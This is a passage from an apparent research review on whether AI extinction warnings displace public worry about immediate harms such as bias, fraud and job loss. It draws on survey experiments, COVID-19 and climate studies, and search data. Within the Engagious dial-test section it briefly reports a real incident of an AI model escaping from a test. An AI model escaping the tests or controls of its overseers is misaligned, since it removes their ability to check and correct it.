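Hoes does not seem to have been hoping for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay by a writer who takes extinction seriously, reports that Hoes announced it online by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The writer found the phrase offensive but took it as a sign that any bias Hoes had was against the result.

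### What five headlines can show

Study 3 could have missed a small effect, but it was large enough to limit how big that effect could be. Its published coefficients and P-values imply that the extinction headlines probably did not lower any of the three ratings of immediate harms by more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scales. That is less than half the drop in Study 2.

The Study 2 result could plausibly be due to chance, given the number of hypotheses. But the studies also differed in ways that could matter. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while each person in Study 3 rated every statement.

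A bigger limitation is that participants read just five headlines once, while critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. Participants had probably also read such warnings before. The Center for AI Safety's statement was already eight months old when Study 1 began, so many people in the control group must have come across the idea that AI could kill everyone. If the first few warnings cause most of the displacement, an experiment in 2024 started too late to detect it.

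The choice of control group also makes the experiment less likely to show crowding out, because its members read nothing about AI. Critics say that extinction stories take the place of stories about bias or fraud, so the natural comparison is with the group that read about immediate risks. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the article's chart shows that extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines about those harms did. If so, replacing stories about immediate harms with extinction stories would do little to reduce that concern, though perhaps only because readers learned nothing new from five headlines about bias. The article gives no coefficients for the comparison between these two groups.

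It also gives none for the reverse effect, whether reading about immediate harms lowers concern about extinction. A commenter on the essay pointed out that nobody should assume the two effects are the same. This matters for the asymmetry Richards and colleagues claimed.

The form of the questions matters most. People who rate each danger separately can give all of them a ten, so rating one higher doesn't force them to rate another lower. This makes separate ratings, like those from Weber's farmers, a good test of the finite pool of worry, the idea that worrying more about one danger makes people worry less about others. But these ratings can't show whether an issue has lost salience.

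Even specialists can rank risks differently when they rate them than when they choose among them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the severity of risks in their own field and then picked the three that worried them most from a list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns. The gap may be partly because the experts rated only risks they knew well but chose from the whole list.

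A ranking or a forced choice would therefore be a harder test of the distraction hypothesis, although it creates some of the competition it is meant to detect. The best evidence would come from asking the same people both to rate the risks and to rank or choose between them. Across the three studies, Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including how people ranked the risks, whether they supported AI policies, whether they would sign a petition, and how important they thought other issues in society were. The article reports only the ratings. The results on other issues would be especially useful, because Zhu's model predicts that extinction would draw most of its new attention from subjects outside AI.

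Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation unsettled.

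### People who put other problems first

Some people see extinction risk from AI as competing with other problems. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research group Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans on Prolific the 2023 statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and asked whether they agreed and why. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories. A comment could fall into more than one category.

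| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 11% of all respondents cited other priorities. The wording probably encouraged this by placing AI next to nuclear war, and many respondents compared the two ("It's not nuclear war bad"). Rethink Priorities noted that people who reject the comparison may still want the government to act on AI.

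Most of the competing concerns that people named were outside AI, and climate change came up especially often. A few people weighed one AI danger against another. One was more afraid of governments using AI on their own citizens than of AI going rogue, and another called AI ethics "definitely undervalued". But most were defending climate or peace as priorities against a newer concern, as Zhu's model would predict.

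Respondents below the median age of 30 cited other priorities more often than the older half did (43.3% against 27.8%). Rethink Priorities found this difference in an exploratory analysis, so another survey would have to confirm it. Respondents' explanations should also be treated with caution, since people often form an opinion first and find a reason when asked. In this survey, competition between issues appears only as an argument against caring about extinction, and no respondent had been persuaded by an extinction warning and then lost interest in the climate.

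### What a story about one harm does to opinion on others

If people think of AI as one subject, bad news about one part of it should lower their opinion of the rest. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports signs of this from a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI uses as much energy as whole countries, another read that it saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated AI's likely effects on scales from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

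The negative text lowered ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. It also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, although the text was only about energy. Ratings of AI's effect on people's own lives and work fell by nearly 6 points each, but these two results did not hold up when Brodeur and colleagues left out their control variables. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies rose by about 5 points.

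The text about energy savings did not improve people's view of AI's effect on humanity. But it made them more willing to pay for a chatbot, even though the text described systems for heating and cooling buildings. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that consumers lump very different technologies together as "AI".

This is shared-category issue attraction, starting from an immediate harm. "Humanity in general" could mean jobs or schools, so the result doesn't show that reading about energy use made people more worried about extinction. The negative text also discussed AI more generally than the positive one, which may be why only the negative text affected broader views.

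In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, the economists Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied whether such effects last and whether people act on them. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned most respondents to read a statement about AI and automation by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician promised growth and new jobs. A balanced version combined the two, and the control group read no statement.

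In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points.

Across the whole survey, nearly 43% of respondents said they would sign one of the three petitions, and about 3% did so. This gap is a reason for caution when reading surveys about what would move people to act.

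A couple of months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again. The statements no longer made any detectable difference to their views on policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and Germany's government had collapsed, which gave people other things to think about. The result still weakens the claim that individual stories distract people from other issues. If a statement about losing jobs has no detectable effect after two months, one extinction headline probably won't suppress concern about bias for long either. Constant coverage still could, because each new story would arrive before the effect of the last had worn off.

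Battiston and colleagues also let people choose as many policies as they liked from a list of nine. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Merely mentioning the subject seems to have made people more willing to support several policies at once. But as with separate ratings, people didn't have to give up one policy to get another.

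### An hour of warnings at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on the evening of 11 March 2026, a much longer exposure to the topic than reading five headlines. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

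About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

How much people moved depended on how much they already knew.

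| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The decline among experts comes from only two people. The rest of the pattern suggests that warnings affect newcomers most, and it supports the suspicion that experiments on people who have already heard the warnings will miss some of that effect.

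The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book with this title, and 93% of the 89 agreed before it began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement. The study had no control group. People who had just listened to the speaker may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have been bored or unconvinced. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin list most of these problems.

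The survey could not test the distraction hypothesis because it did not ask about any other danger. It would have been a stronger test than the headline experiments if it had included two or three questions about bias and jobs and had also been given to a similar audience at a talk on another subject.

### Crowding out between remedies

These experiments test whether concern about one problem reduces concern about another. Offering one policy can also reduce support for another that addresses the same problem. The best-known example is from climate policy, in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019), which reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when participants were also offered a mild measure that enrolled households in renewable electricity by default.

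"Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax" suggested that a green-energy default gave people false hope of solving climate change without much cost. Support for the tax recovered when the researchers told participants how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less expensive. Participants still cared about the climate but thought an easier measure would take care of it.

For AI, the closest parallel is between weak and strong versions of the same law, such as a voluntary testing scheme that might reduce support for compulsory licences. The parallel with extinction and immediate harms is looser, because a law on one is not meant to fix the other. A voter who follows the subject closely would see that testing models for dangerous abilities does not address biased hiring software. But the people in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues seemed to treat AI as a single thing. Someone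 who thinks that way might hear that the government has passed an AI safety law and assume that it has dealt with AI.

A researcher could test this by telling half of a sample that such a law had passed, then asking everyone whether they wanted a law on biased software. Support for the software law could fall even if ratings of concern did not change, and the headline experiments would not have detected that drop.

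### Which messages move people

Campaigners have also run their own tests to find out which message wins the most support, but they rarely check how those messages affect support for anything else.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public in AI risk. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The four say early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do badly. But they were also arguing for a strategy based on everyday concerns, which the results support.

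The 18 messages included three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score. It shows how the messages rank and how much more compelling one message is than another.

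Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also scored very well, and their scores were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average.

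Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The message test didn't examine any of these explanations. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which influenced public opinion about nuclear war. They respond that audiences then knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities firsthand.

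The scores are relative, so a message can score lower than one about children and still persuade a lot of people. The test therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme". Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which the petition experiment suggests people do badly. The winning theme has a weakness too, because people in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

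None of this shows that extinction messages weaken the others. Finding that out would require showing some people an extinction message first and seeing whether the one about jobs then lost its appeal. The test does suggest that an extinction warning, at least in the autumn of 2025, was unlikely to displace people's concerns about jobs or children. That is hard to reconcile with the critics' view that the extinction story is so dramatic that nothing can compete with it. But editors respond to clicks, and what people click on may differ from what they find a compelling reason to act.

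Campaigners already cite this research when they discuss strategy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, for example, uses Hoes and Gilardi's result to argue that campaigns should open with something closer to people's everyday lives.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the two kinds of concern in one message. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. Engagious, a message-testing firm, held two rounds in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, to find a case for safety rules that worked with all four groups. The summary doesn't name a client or give the number of participants.

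The script that did best went through four stages:

1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with a recent example of a model behaving dangerously.
3. Future problems, including people using AI to cause catastrophes or control others, and AI itself becoming a threat.
4. Government measures, such as federal testing, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

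In July, the script backed its claims about future catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an AI model had escaped from a test. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

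Engagious credits the incident, and that may be right, but it had made other changes too. In the August script, it openly admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The summary doesn't mention a version that began with extinction and moved on to jobs, so the groups can show that people accepted the case in this order, but not that the order mattered.

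They do show one message in which present and future dangers reinforced each other. The present dangers made the speaker credible, and the incident connected them to the future ones. This resembles the attraction that Zhu found with the recession, except that here a scriptwriter built the connection deliberately. A news story about extinction that mentions no present harm lacks that connection.

The participants' views on policy depended less on the script. In July, when the argument about catastrophe was not persuading conservatives, people supported all six measures that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some of the men feared that the United States would restrict itself while China did not. Liberals were more likely to doubt that the government would enforce the rules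 competently.

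## Natural experiments in which one threat took over the news

To test crowding out on a national scale, researchers use natural experiments, in which an outside event, rather than an experimenter, changes what people see and hear. A pandemic, for example, can keep a whole country reading about one subject for six months, which no survey experiment can do.

Such an event is a better test than an ordinary trend because its cause has nothing to do with the issue that might lose attention. The release of ChatGPT does not qualify, because it drew attention to extinction and other AI issues alike. COVID-19 comes closer, since climate change did not cause it to spread in early 2020. If people talked less about the climate as cases rose, the pandemic is the likely reason. The test is still imperfect because lockdowns also stopped climate marches, and the loss of those marches would have reduced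 attention to the climate even if people had plenty to spare.

### COVID-19 and the climate

The most detailed of these studies is *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Elke Weber, whose work on Argentine farmers had popularized the idea of a finite pool of worry. They followed the United States, Italy and China through the pandemic and found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

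A 2020 version of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, describes the data. Between December 2019 and August 2020, Sisco and colleagues collected about 15,000 survey responses in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. They also surveyed about 5,000 Americans in April 2020. In the six cities, they asked people how much they worried about, thought about and discussed several problems, and compared the answers with the number of new COVID-19 cases.

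The table gives the results from the supplement to the 2020 version. Each figure is the change in people's answers when daily cases increase about 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural log scale).

| Problem | Worry | Thought | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Terrorism | +0.001 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.01 (not significant) |

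As cases rose, people thought less about the climate and worried about it more, but both changes were tiny. If daily cases rose a thousandfold, thought about the climate would fall by about 0.07 points, while worry about the economy would rise by about 0.4 points.

The economy and jobs gained on every measure, including tweets and news articles, where climate change and terrorism lost. The pandemic was closing businesses, so stories about the virus were often also about work. In Zhu's study, the recession had similarly gained from news about the Gulf conflict.

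Sisco and colleagues argued that "worry begets worry". Among the Americans they surveyed in April 2020, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 was associated with 0.49 points more worry about the climate, with party, ideology, age and income held constant. The equivalent figure was 0.17 for the economy and close to zero for illegal immigration. People who were more worried about the virus were also more supportive of a set of four climate policies in all three countries, and this link was strongest in the United States.

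These comparisons are between different people, so a shared outlook might explain them. Someone who trusts scientists, for example, is likely to worry about both viruses and climate change. Differences in general anxiety fit less well, because they would not explain why worry about illegal immigration did not rise too. The stronger evidence is that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about the climate also tended to rise. Sisco and colleagues found that seeing the two problems as similar explained only part of this link.

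### The same people, 14 months apart

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom about climate change in April 2019. In June 2020, three months into lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again. Because the same people answered both times, a difference between their answers could not come from a different mix of respondents.

Views on climate change had hardly changed. On three of four questions about how serious it was, the average answer did not move significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness "for you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

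Evensen and colleagues then asked people to choose which was the bigger threat to the future, COVID-19 or climate change.

| Threat to | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The UK | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

The words "to the future" probably favored climate change, which most people think of as a long-term problem, but the result is still remarkable for a country under lockdown.

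School strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires also took place during the 14 months, and they might have raised concern about climate change enough to hide any drop caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues tested this and found no difference between people who had heard of these events and people who had not in how their views of the seriousness of climate change had shifted.

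Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also analysed almost 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% from March to August 2020. Climate tweets were less common in every month after the pandemic began than in any month before it.

Climate change lost 56% of its tweets, far more than it would have lost if the pandemic had drawn evenly on every subject. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total in those months, so an even draw would have reduced climate change tweets by about 1.5%, or several times that if we allow for pandemic tweets that used other words. Perhaps people who tweeted about the climate were especially likely to switch to a new global emergency. If so, climate change suffered the stronger kind of crowding out, in which a new issue draws attention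 most heavily from a neighbouring cause.

Part of the fall may have been a return to normal, though. Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations in September 2019 had sent web searches for climate change to levels not seen in years, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). Interest would probably have dropped from that peak anyway.

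The pattern on Facebook was similar. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared there between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as the virus spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again. This suggests that people were still able to pay attention to the climate during the pandemic, but did so only when disasters struck.

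### Evidence that worry fell too

Some researchers think the pandemic reduced worry about climate change as well as attention to it. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, studied nearly 19 million tweets and found that people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, and that those tweets contained less fear and anger.

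*When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), an announcement from Stony Brook University, where Smirnov and Hsieh both worked, reports that tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. The number of these tweets fell, not just their share of all tweets, even though Twitter was gaining users. Smirnov and Hsieh allowed for media coverage, natural disasters and political events, so a shortage of climate news does not explain the drop.

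A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), directly addressed the distinction between attention and worry. It covered nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022 and used three word lists to measure emotion. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions in the tweets declined during surges of COVID-19. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

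Tweets are a poor measure of worry, however, because people choose what to tweet about. If the people most frightened about the climate spend a month tweeting about hospitals instead, the average climate tweet becomes calmer even though nobody is less afraid. A survey avoids this problem by asking people about the climate whether or not they feel like talking about it.

But the surveys don't all agree either. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) reports that decline in panel data from the same country that Evensen and colleagues studied. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) reports a small decrease in climate concern among a Norwegian panel of 7,998 people. Stefkovics and colleagues found that climate concern rose in several European countries.

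The surveys may disagree partly because they used different questions. Evensen and colleagues mostly asked whether climate change was real and serious, and suggested that later studies use measures closer to feeling. A person can remain convinced that a problem is serious while worrying less about it. Still, attention seems much easier to displace than worry. The surveys that report how much concern changed found only small increases or decreases, while measures of what people posted and shared fell by a third, a half or even 80%.

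The University of Colorado's article describes experiments in which people found a risk more frightening when they paid attention to it, so a problem that gets little attention for long enough could come to seem less alarming. Evensen and colleagues finished in June 2020 and Sisco and colleagues that August, too early to detect a slow decline in worry. The follow-up on Twitter ran until 2022, and the weakening link it found is some evidence against such a decline.

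Support for policy could also fall without much change in worry. In survey experiments by Genschel and colleagues, Europeans who read a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than people who read only about the climate. Rinscheid and Koos found no such drop in an experiment on Germans' willingness to support climate action during the war in Ukraine.

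### Worry in a country at war

If people's capacity for worry were strictly limited, those living through a war should worry little about the weather. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) tested this in *Beyond the finite pool of worry* with a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine in September and October 2023, about 19 months after the full-scale Russian invasion. It asked how much the war had affected their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years.

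More than half answered 10, meaning their lives had changed completely. Of this group, 56% were worried about the weather, compared with 44% of people who put the war's effect at 5 or below. After adjusting for sex, age, region and whether people lived in a town, Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the worst-affected group as in the least affected. People who answered 6 to 9 did not differ significantly from the least affected.

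Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that severe trauma makes people alert to other ways in which the systems around them could fail. There are also more ordinary explanations. Somebody who gives the highest answer to one question may do the same with the next. A family with a damaged roof and an unreliable power supply has more reason to fear a storm. And the people who suffered most may have been more worried about the climate all along, which can't be ruled out without a survey from before the war.

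The Ukrainian survey is a weaker natural experiment than the pandemic studies because it compares people within a war rather than the same people before and after its start. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflict. But the Ukrainian survey does rule out a simple version of the finite pool of worry, in which the people with the most to worry about would be the least worried about anything else.

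### Two culprits for one disaster

A pandemic and climate change are separate subjects, but critics of extinction warnings often object to which story gets told within a single subject, AI. A shipwreck is the closest parallel to this narrower complaint.

On 16 April 2014 the South Korean ferry *Sewol* capsized, killing more than 300 people, most of them teenagers on a school trip. The public was angry at President Park Geun-hye's government for botching the rescue. Then the newspapers turned to the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu, who led a religious cult and became the target of a nationwide manhunt. The government's opponents suspected it of using Yu as a scapegoat.

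Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, tested whether attention to Yu displaced attention to the government. For each of the 122 days after the sinking, they searched news sites, Twitter and blogs for items about the ferry that mentioned the government, and for items that mentioned Yu. Allowing for the day of the week and long-term trends, they estimated that when attention to Yu rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its typical daily variation), attention to the government fell by 0.29 standard deviations.

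| Where | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| All online news | −0.29 |
| *Joongang* (conservative) | −0.28 |
| *Donga* (conservative) | −0.37 |
| *Hankyoreh* (liberal) | −0.42 |
| *Kyunghyang* (liberal) | −0.38 |
| Twitter | −0.36 |
| Blogs | −0.25 |

The liberal papers had reason to keep the pressure on a conservative president, yet they showed the pattern at least as strongly as the conservative papers. So the displacement did not depend on editors wanting to protect the government. It also appeared on Twitter and blogs, which have no fixed number of pages. Jang and Park took this as a sign that the limit is in people's minds, but Twitter users may just have been following the press, since tweets about Yu tended to come after news stories about him.

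Jang and Park's hypothesis is about the number of stories, but their chart shows proportions. Yu's share of attention rose sharply when the police found him dead. A burst of stories about his death would have lowered the government's share even if newspapers had printed as many stories about the government as before. If the coefficients also come from proportions, some of the apparent displacement is just a result of how shares are calculated.

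Jang and Park also counted mentions, not blame. A story might name Yu in order to ask why regulators had let his ferry sail.

### When lost airtime costs lives

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. A year earlier they had covered an Indian storm of about the same size. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster, which released American aid, but made no declaration for the later one.

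Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, investigated whether this was a coincidence by examining about 5,200 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered roughly a tenth of them, and the government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19%.

Worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would prove little. Eisensee and Strömberg instead used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", both of which affected coverage but had nothing to do with how badly the victims needed help. They measured news pressure as the number of minutes that the evening news gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the top three items took up 16 and a half minutes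 of a half-hour programme.

| Circumstances | Chance of coverage | Chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| During the Olympics | 5 points lower | 6 points lower |
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three items | 4 points lower | 3 points lower |

These effects are large, given that only a tenth of disasters get coverage and a fifth get relief. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American relief. A disaster when news pressure was highest had to kill about six times as many as one when it was lowest.

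News coverage made no difference to whether most disasters got relief, because they were either severe enough to get it anyway, like a huge earthquake, or too small to get it at all, like a minor landslide. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that reached the news only when little else was happening, it raised the chance by around 70 points, though with a wide margin of error.

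Eisensee and Strömberg also tested whether big stories might affect relief by distracting officials directly, rather than through television. The Olympics would keep few ambassadors from declaring a disaster, and the result held without the most political Games. The estimated effect of coverage on relief was also about the same, though less precise, when they excluded the third of each year with the highest news pressure.

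The Olympics made the networks less likely to cover a disaster, but coverage of a similar disaster made them more likely to. They were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

### What carries over to AI

The pandemic studies examined whether an immediate danger reduced worry about a distant one. With AI, the question is whether warnings about a distant danger, extinction, reduce worry about dangers people can already see, such as fraud or job loss. The virus barely reduced worry about the climate even while it was killing thousands of people a day, so it would be surprising if a warning about something that may never happen did more to reduce worry about losing a job. AI has also not had a shock on the pandemic's scale, even during the news surge of September 2026.

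Earlier studies, however, found that concern about the climate fell during the recession that began in 2008. Evensen and colleagues suggested that it had since become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. Long familiarity may have protected it. Few people have worried about biased software or chatbots for that long, so concern about them could be as easy to displace as concern about the climate was in 2008.

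The bigger difference is that AI's extinction risk and its immediate harms involve the same technology, the same few companies and, potentially, the same laws. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people judge risks, found that people see a pandemic and climate change as alike in many ways, but they are clearly separate subjects. Compared with that pair, two dangers from one technology could draw more attention to each other, as two floods do, or compete for attention more directly, as Yu and the government did.

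Whether extinction news increases or reduces attention to another AI harm probably depends on how easily that harm fits into the story. Job loss fits easily, so it may get more attention, as the economy did from news about the virus. Biased hiring software is less relevant to extinction and may lose attention, as terrorism did in 2020 because reporters covering the virus had no reason to mention it.

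A company's negligence is more like the government's role in the *Sewol* disaster. The critics' case is strongest here, because a reporter with room for one explanation of an escaped model may blame the machine and leave out the engineers, as Ball complained.

Eisensee and Strömberg's result applies best to decisions that resemble disaster declarations, which one official can make quickly and which could go either way. A regulator deciding whether to investigate a chatbot after a complaint from parents is in a similar position to the ambassador in India, and a week of headlines about extinction, or about the Olympics, could change the decision. A bill with committed sponsors and months of hearings ahead is less likely to be affected by any one week's news.

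## Polls, news coverage and searches about AI since 2023

News about extinction from AI has surged twice, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026. Both surges are visible in Google searches, newspaper archives and opinion polls. This evidence is more relevant to the critics' complaint than evidence from a pandemic or a ferry disaster, because it concerns AI itself. But it is harder to interpret, because the events that prompt extinction warnings, such as the release of a powerful new model, also give people reasons to worry about their jobs.

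### The first surge

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for shutting down AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction.

Late that year Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp, checked whether interest in other AI issues had declined. He used Google search data from January 2022 onwards on 14 subjects. Four were the topics of algorithmic bias, AI ethics, copyright and lethal autonomous weapons. The others were five advocates who focus on immediate harms, including Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru, and five organisations, including Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League.

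Comparing searches before and after the surge would not have been enough, because ChatGPT was making people curious about everything to do with AI. Grunewald therefore assumed a simple causal model:

- General interest in AI affects both interest in extinction and interest in the other subject.
- Interest in extinction may also affect interest in the other subject directly.
- Whatever else affects one of these three has nothing to do with whatever else affects the others.

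Under these assumptions, he could hold general interest in AI constant and see whether people searched less for, say, copyright when they searched more for extinction. The table shows his estimates, in standard deviations, for the four topics and for the only two advocates or organisations for which he found a clear effect. The last column compares searches after the surge with those between ChatGPT's release and the surge.

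| Subject | Effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender (linguist) | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

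An effect of 0.3 is modest, about the difference between an average week and one that ranks above 62% of weeks. The estimates for the other eight subjects were between −0.1 and +0.2, and Grunewald could not distinguish any of them from zero.

Copyright provides the strongest evidence for the distraction hypothesis in these data. Searches for copyright rose more than searches for any other subject, but according to the model, they would have risen further if people had been less interested in extinction. A simple before-and-after comparison would show only the increase.

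Grunewald concedes that the model probably leaves out confounders, meaning other causes that affect both kinds of search, and he calls the evidence weak. For example, if a group of novelists sued an AI company in a month when nobody was talking about extinction, the resulting difference in searches would be wrongly counted as displacement. Also, many people who search for copyright aren't thinking about AI.

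He also checked the model by testing whether interest in extinction increased searches for people who warn about it. It mostly did, but the effect for Yudkowsky was only 0.1. Oddly, the effect was larger for Bender, who campaigns on AI's present harms, than for Yudkowsky, whose article helped start the surge. Either the estimates are very noisy or the surge drew an unusual amount of attention to people who disagreed with the warnings.

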